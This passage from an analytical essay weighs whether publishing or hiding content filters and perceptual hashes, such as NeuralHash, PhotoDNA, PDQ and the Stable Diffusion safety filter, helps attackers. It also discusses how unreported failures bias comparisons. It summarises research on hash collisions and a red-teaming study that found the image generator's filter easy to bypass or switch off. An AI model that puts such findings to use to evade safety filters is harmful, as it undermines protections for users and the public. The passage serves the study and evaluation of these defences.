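The system never went into operation, so nobody knows how well the second hash would have worked. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) says that Apple delayed the system in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. In a letter to a child-safety group, Apple (2023) attributed the decision to risks to users' privacy and security, including pressure to scan for other kinds of content. The letter doesn't mention the extraction of NeuralHash, so the case isn't good evidence that exposure led Apple to drop the project.

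In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested NeuralHash, which is still on Apple's devices. After about 65,000 evaluations, they found unaltered photographs of different faces that shared a hash. If the hashes had been evenly spread, finding a match should have taken roughly 280 trillion evaluations. Apple reproduced all the results and said it was looking for solutions. The researchers didn't need to know how NeuralHash works, but they needed a copy they could run as often as they liked. Offline access therefore helped the people checking the system, just as it would have helped attackers.

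Microsoft has never published PhotoDNA, the algorithm that more than 150 organisations use to find abuse images. This secrecy didn't keep it from outsiders, who can run working versions after several leaks, and it probably delayed an independent check of the algorithm's accuracy. Official reports still give a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace that figure to a 2019 report by PhotoDNA's co-creator that doesn't explain the method behind it, and they know of no rigorous independent test. They found nearly matching hashes for different images after 25,000 to 130,000 evaluations, depending on how close a match had to be.

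Facebook released its image hash, PDQ, as open source in 2019. Comparing how often people evade PDQ and PhotoDNA in practice would provide valuable evidence on whether publication helps attackers, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Any difference in evasion might also have nothing to do with secrecy, because the two hashes use different designs.

The developers of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, supplied a safety filter but obscured how it worked. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) found that the filter was easy to bypass and that it targeted sexual content but ignored violence and gore. Hiding the design did little to stop misuse, because anyone running the model on their own computer could switch the filter off. But it kept other developers who relied on the filter from knowing that they needed another one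 for violence. A company can avoid that problem by documenting which categories its classifier covers, whether or not it releases the weights.

### Failures that nobody reported

Outside researchers were able to bring all four of these cases to public attention because they had something to study. Secret filters that work leave no public record, and those that fail may not leave one either. Attackers who get past a secret filter have no reason to announce it, and the company may not notice or may fix the problem quietly.

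The resulting bias could be large. Suppose attackers defeat 10 of 20 published filters and 10 of 20 secret ones. If outsiders report eight of the published filters' failures but only two of the secret ones', published filters will appear to fail four times as often, although the true rates are equal. The bias could also lead people to miss a real advantage of secrecy, if they wrongly assumed that most failures of secret filters go unreported.

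The four cases also provide little evidence for Mavroudis's prediction that publication leads to stronger defences. Proofpoint mainly relied on an engine it already had, and Apple and Microsoft were still considering their responses when Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel wrote their paper. To test the prediction, researchers would have to follow a published classifier through several versions and measure whether each was harder to defeat than the last. They would also need a similar history for a private classifier, which only its owner could supply.
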